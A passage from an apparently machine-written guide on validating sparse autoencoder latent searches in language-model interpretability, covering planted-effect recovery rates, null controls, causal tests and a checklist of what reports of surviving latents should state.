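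1. Flip the labels at random in whole families, as when estimating chance survivors.
2. Choose a latent that fires about as often as the one being sought, and rearrange its responses so that a set share of them, such as 95%, fall on refused requests.
3. Run every filter and record whether the latent survives.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times for each effect size and firing rate of interest.

The recovery rate can be calculated directly in simple cases. Suppose that all pairs are independent, and that the planted latent responds in a quarter of them and has the right sign in 95% of its responses.

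| Rule | Recovered with 40 pairs | Recovered with 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten responses, all with the same sign | 31% | 36% |
| At least ten responses, at least 90% with the same sign | 49% | 85% |

Doubling the data barely helps under the stricter rule, because each extra response is another chance for an exception. It helps much more under the looser rule.

The recovery rate also limits what an empty list can rule out. If each real latent has an independent probability $R$ of being recovered, the chance of missing all of $K$ real latents is

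$$(1-R)^K.$$

With a recovery rate of 31%, a search for five real latents would miss all of them about 16% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% would require nine real latents. With a recovery rate of 85%, two would be enough.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the "keys" prompts, the number of failures fell from 61 to 19, so a latent needed an effect roughly twice as large to pass the correction. Thirty-one latents still had a Cohen's $d$ above 0.8, but only five passed. The drop from 146 passing latents to five therefore reflects lost data as well as the removal of a confound.

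### Planting effects elsewhere in the search

Rearranging a latent's responses tests only the filters. To test the dictionary as well, the researcher can add a known direction to the residual stream on the refused prompts and run the SAE again. If the dictionary has no latent close to that direction, the search may fail no matter how many prompts there are.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests SAE training in a similar way. It takes nearly perpendicular decoder directions from an existing Gemma SAE, combines them at random to simulate activations, and trains new SAEs of different widths on these activations. Because the true features are known, the researchers can measure how many of them each SAE represents (recall) and how many of its active latents are correct (precision).

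Causal tests need known positives too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used the model's gradients to calculate directions that should affect the prediction of a particular token, then ran its ablation test on them. In two SAEs for Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the real candidates and none of the matched controls. If the candidates were as easy to detect as the gradient directions, the share with a real effect would be about $0.40/0.90 \approx 44\%$, so missed detections would account for few of the candidates that failed.

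In two SAEs for the larger Pythia-410M, removing the known directions often had the wrong effect, so a failed test in those SAEs is hard to interpret. Across all four SAEs, activating a latent where it was normally inactive supported 65% of candidates, while ablation supported 45%.

Known positives sometimes come from earlier research. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structure. Four latents responded to zinc-binding sites, and a fifth responded to a histidine in a known protein motif. Biological annotations supported all five, but their stability scores were between 0.21 and 0.41, so a search that filtered out scores below the cutoff of 0.5 would have discarded them.

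### What a report should state

A reader can judge a count of survivors only if the report also gives:

- the width of the dictionary, the number of latents that fired in the search, and any selection before scoring;
- the number of prompts, pairs and families, and which of these are independent;
- every filter in order, with the number of latents left after each, and whether it is a test or a quota;
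- any token position, score or threshold chosen after seeing results;
- the average number of survivors when the whole search runs on shuffled labels;
- the recovery rate for planted effects of a stated size and firing rate;
- the number of survivors before and after grouping near-duplicates;
- each survivor's effect on new prompts, and its results in other dictionaries, cue tests and interventions with matched controls;
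- the number of latents that a test could not assess, listed separately from those that failed it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* is a good example to follow for the last of these. It started with a quota of 600 latents and reported that 191 had too few examples of their concept for the ablation test and four had no suitable control. Counting those 195 as failures would have lowered the success rate from 45% to about 30%.

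It also helps to say what kind of evidence supports each surviving candidate. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* does this by using separate terms for candidate, validated and causal latents.

A short report of the invented refusal search might read: "We searched 32,768 live latents with 40 pairs in eight families. Of the 1,500 latents that responded in ten pairs, 12 had the same sign every time. We would expect about three by chance if pairs are independent, and about 12 if signs are constant within families. The filters recover 31% of planted latents that respond in a quarter of pairs with 95% agreement." At that recovery rate, if nine of the survivors are real, the search probably missed about 20 others like them.
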